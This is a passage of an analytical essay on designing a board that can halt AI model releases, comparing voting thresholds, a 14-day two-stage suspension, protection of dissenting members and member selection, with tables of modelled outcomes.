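Legislatures and courts have rules similar to one that lets two of five members stop a release, though such a rule may look undemocratic. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) defines a submajority rule as one that lets a voting minority change the status quo. A supermajority rule lets a minority block a change. If releases go ahead by default, letting two of five members stop one is a submajority rule. If releases need four votes for approval, the same two members can block one under a supermajority rule.

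Most of Vermeule's examples let a minority start a process or make something public. One fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can demand a recorded vote, and 16 senators can file a petition to end a debate. At the US Supreme Court, four of the nine justices are enough to grant a case a hearing.

Critics of such rules say that a minority's decision will not last, because the majority can reverse it. The Supreme Court has this problem in principle. According to *Interpreting Government Practices* (2025), by the legal scholar Akhil Amar, four justices can ordinarily ensure that a case gets full written and oral argument. But five can dismiss any case at any time, even if the other four object.

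Vermeule replies that other rules and customs can protect the minority's decision, or that an institution can give minorities power only over decisions that are hard to reverse, such as making information public.

Both replies are useful for a halting body. A halt is easy to reverse. If two of five members could stop a release and the other three could immediately restart it, the halt would have no effect, so the rules would have to protect it for a fixed time. The majority can't reverse what members have already learned, however, so the rules could let any two members order an outside test, or require the company to show them evidence it has withheld, without giving them the power to halt a release.

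### Suspending a release before deciding on it

A two-stage rule lets a minority halt a release briefly but requires a majority to prolong the halt. For example, any two members of a five-member body could suspend a release for 14 days. The suspension would then end unless three members voted to extend it until the company had fixed the problem.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* contains a similar rule for stopping the training of a model. Any member of the technical staff could order a halt through a single point of contact. Staff might then have to justify the halt in writing within an hour and, if the threat seemed credible, take it to the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would normally make the final decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a short emergency stop that only an independent body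 could extend, with a fast right of appeal.

The value of the two-stage rule depends on what members learn during the 14 days. If they learn nothing and vote the same way again, the body halts exactly the models that a simple three-vote threshold would have halted, and it delays another 20.5% of safe models for two weeks.

The result is much better if the suspension produces new evidence. Suppose outside testers examine the model and each member then judges it afresh, voting to extend the halt for 85% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The first vote suspends 96.9% of dangerous models, and the second extends the halt for 97.3% of those, so the body keeps 94.3% of dangerous models off the market.

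The table assumes that a 14-day delay does a tenth as much harm as a full false halt, which is reasonable if a model normally stays on sale for about five months before its successor arrives. The other assumptions about harm are the same as before.

| Rule for five members | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | Safe models only delayed | Cost per 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes to halt | 83.7% | 5.8% | 0% | 383 |
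| Two votes to halt | 96.9% | 26.3% | 0% | 319 |
| Two stages, nothing learned | 83.7% | 5.8% | 20.5% | 403 |
| Two stages, better evidence | 94.3% | 0.2% | 26.0% | 141 |

With better evidence, the two-stage rule still does less harm overall than a simple two-vote threshold, unless a 14-day delay does at least 80% as much harm as a full false halt. The two-stage rule also limits outside testing, because the body suspends about 277 of every 1,000 releases and testers can concentrate on those.

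The improvement in accuracy is the weakest of these assumptions. Outside reviews are slow, so 14 days would be enough only if testers already had access to the model. If members reconsidered a release without better evidence and voted independently of their first vote, the body would catch 81.1% of dangerous models. A single vote with a threshold of three would catch more, because reconsideration gives a dangerous model a second chance to be cleared for release.

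Lost seats weaken the two-stage rule, as they do majority voting, because a suspension lasts only if three members vote to extend it. Even with the better evidence, the share of dangerous models halted falls from 94.3% to 81.6% with one lost seat and to 48.1% with two. A simple two-vote threshold would still halt 78.4% with two lost seats.

Requiring three votes to resume the release after the 14 days would solve part of this problem. A body with two empty seats would then halt about 78% of dangerous models instead of 48%. But the rule would not help against two members who always side with the company, since they would vote to resume. Letting a separate outside body decide on the extension, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, would protect against both.

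### The cost of stopping safe models

The most obvious objection to a low threshold is that it halts too many safe models. The two-vote rule halts over a quarter of them. A company whose safe models are halted that often will try to weaken the body, so a rule that looks best in theory may not last.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example of an even lower threshold. Before a rocket launch, a single "no-go" from any station in mission control holds the rocket. On a body of five, a rule like this would stop about two thirds of safe models. The rule makes more sense in mission control because each station watches a different system, so a controller who reports a fault knows something the others don't, whereas the members of a halting body mostly read the same report.

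The two-stage rule answers much of the objection, because most mistaken suspensions would last only 14 days. It would also let two overcautious members only delay each release, whereas a simple two-vote rule would let them block every release permanently. The rules would have to forbid the same members from suspending the same release again without new evidence.

### Rivals who do not wait

Competitors can keep releasing models while one company's oversight body deliberates. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a company's spending on safety, which puts pressure on the company to let its commitments erode.

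A simple model in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pressure. The paper proposes vetoes over the military use of AI research, with triggers set in advance, collective decisions and a right of appeal. In the model, each actor gains some prestige from restraint but loses funding and other advantages. With the paper's default values and no veto, restraint settles at 15% of the maximum. A veto raises it to whatever level the rules require, but only because the model assumes that the veto binds everyone, whereas a halting body inside one company binds only that company.

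Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the power to stop a release should take effect only after a set number of companies have agreed to it, as treaties do. This protects the first company to sign but leaves the public unprotected until enough others agree. A company could instead adopt the 14-day suspension on its own and let longer halts take effect once its rivals had signed. Two weeks is short compared with the time between major models, though the delay could still cost the company some sales.

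Companies could also share one halting body. Schuett and colleagues note that an outside board could contract with more than one company, which would let it build expertise and spread its costs. Every company would then face the same standard, and none would gain from having a more lenient body. But one misjudgment by the shared body could lead to the release of several dangerous models.

Only public authorities can bind a company that refuses to join. As late as April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported that no institution could compel a leading developer to delay or withdraw a model. The US issued its order against Anthropic two months later.

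### Pressure on the members who object

A low threshold puts pressure on a few people. If two members halt a release worth billions of dollars, the company's executives will know whom to blame, and one of the two may back down.

The voting arithmetic suggests that a three-vote threshold on the same body would be more vulnerable. One member's retreat lets a model out only when the number of halt votes exactly equals the threshold. Suppose one member backed down in half of those cases. With five members and three votes, exact ties with the threshold occur for 30.9% of dangerous models, and the share of dangerous models stopped would fall from 83.7% to 68.3%. With five members and two votes, they occur for 13.2%, and the share stopped would fall from 96.9% to 90.3%. With nine members and three votes, they occur for 2.1%, and the share stopped would fall from 99.6% to 98.5%.

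These figures assume that members of each body are equally likely to give in. In practice, someone with one ally is probably under more pressure than someone with two, which would narrow the gap between the two five-member designs. A larger body still gives more protection, because it usually has more votes than it needs.

Formal bans on retaliation may not be enough. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred US government employees from using official channels for dissent, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies prohibit it. It recommends letting dissenters stay anonymous by having someone else present their case. Tiell and colleagues suggest that one member could report all of a committee's decisions while individual votes stay secret.

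Secret votes would make members less accountable to the public, but publishing each member's vote a year after the decision would be a reasonable compromise. The pressure from a launch date would be over by then, and members would still know that the public would eventually see how they voted.

### Finding enough qualified members

In the arithmetic, nine members outperform five only if the extra four are about as good as the others, and that condition is hard to meet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. A long record of publishing on machine learning therefore doesn't guarantee that someone can judge a dangerous model.

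Suppose a body of nine has five members who each vote to halt 70% of dangerous models and four who each vote to halt only 40%, while all nine vote to halt 20% of safe ones. With a three-vote threshold, the body stops 96.7% of dangerous models and 26.2% of safe ones. The five stronger members alone, with a two-vote threshold, stop 96.9% and 26.3%, so in this case the four weaker members add cost without improving the results.

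A body with few qualified members can also save their time. Tiell and colleagues describe an expedited review, common in research ethics, in which one member checks a proposal that seems unlikely to raise serious concerns and either clears it or sends it to the full committee. A halting body could review minor model updates this way, but it should do so sparingly because the member who clears an update is the only safeguard.

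### What rests on evidence and what on assumptions

Whether a five-member body should require two votes or three to halt a release depends mainly on assumptions about the members' accuracy, the share of models that are dangerous, and the relative harm of false releases and false halts. In the earlier arithmetic, two votes justified a halt if a false release did more than 76 times as much harm as a false halt.

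Members' accuracy matters least. If they voted to halt only 60% of dangerous models and as many as 30% of safe ones, the figure would be 66 instead of 76. But if 0.5% of models were dangerous instead of 2%, it would be 308. People who disagree about the threshold therefore probably disagree about how common dangerous models are or how much harm they would do, and writing down their estimates could help them make progress.

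Other choices have some evidence behind them, though almost none of it comes from bodies that halt AI releases.

| Choice | Basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than 16 voting members | German companies that had to enlarge their boards became less profitable | Measures profit, not safety |
| Five members or nine | Voting arithmetic; student groups of four and eight scored almost the same | No study of real halting bodies |
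| Two votes or three | Voting arithmetic | Depends on assumed harm and frequency |
| Members vote at the same time | FDA committees before and after 2007 | No comparison group |
| A threshold that allows for lost seats | Voting arithmetic; the Federal Election Commission's years without a quorum | Few cases |
| A 14-day suspension | Proposals and practice in other fields | Nobody has tested it on AI releases |

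A company could replace some of the assumptions with measurements. Tiell and colleagues suggest auditing a committee by giving it test cases. For a halting body, staff or outside investigators could prepare files of evidence about past models, some with serious problems that were discovered later and some without. Members who had not seen the files before would vote on each one separately.

If five members each judged 20 files about dangerous models, the company would have 100 judgments. That would be enough to estimate the members' average accuracy to within about nine percentage points, if their errors were independent. The test would also show whether the errors were independent, because members who shared a misreading would keep making the same mistakes on the same files.
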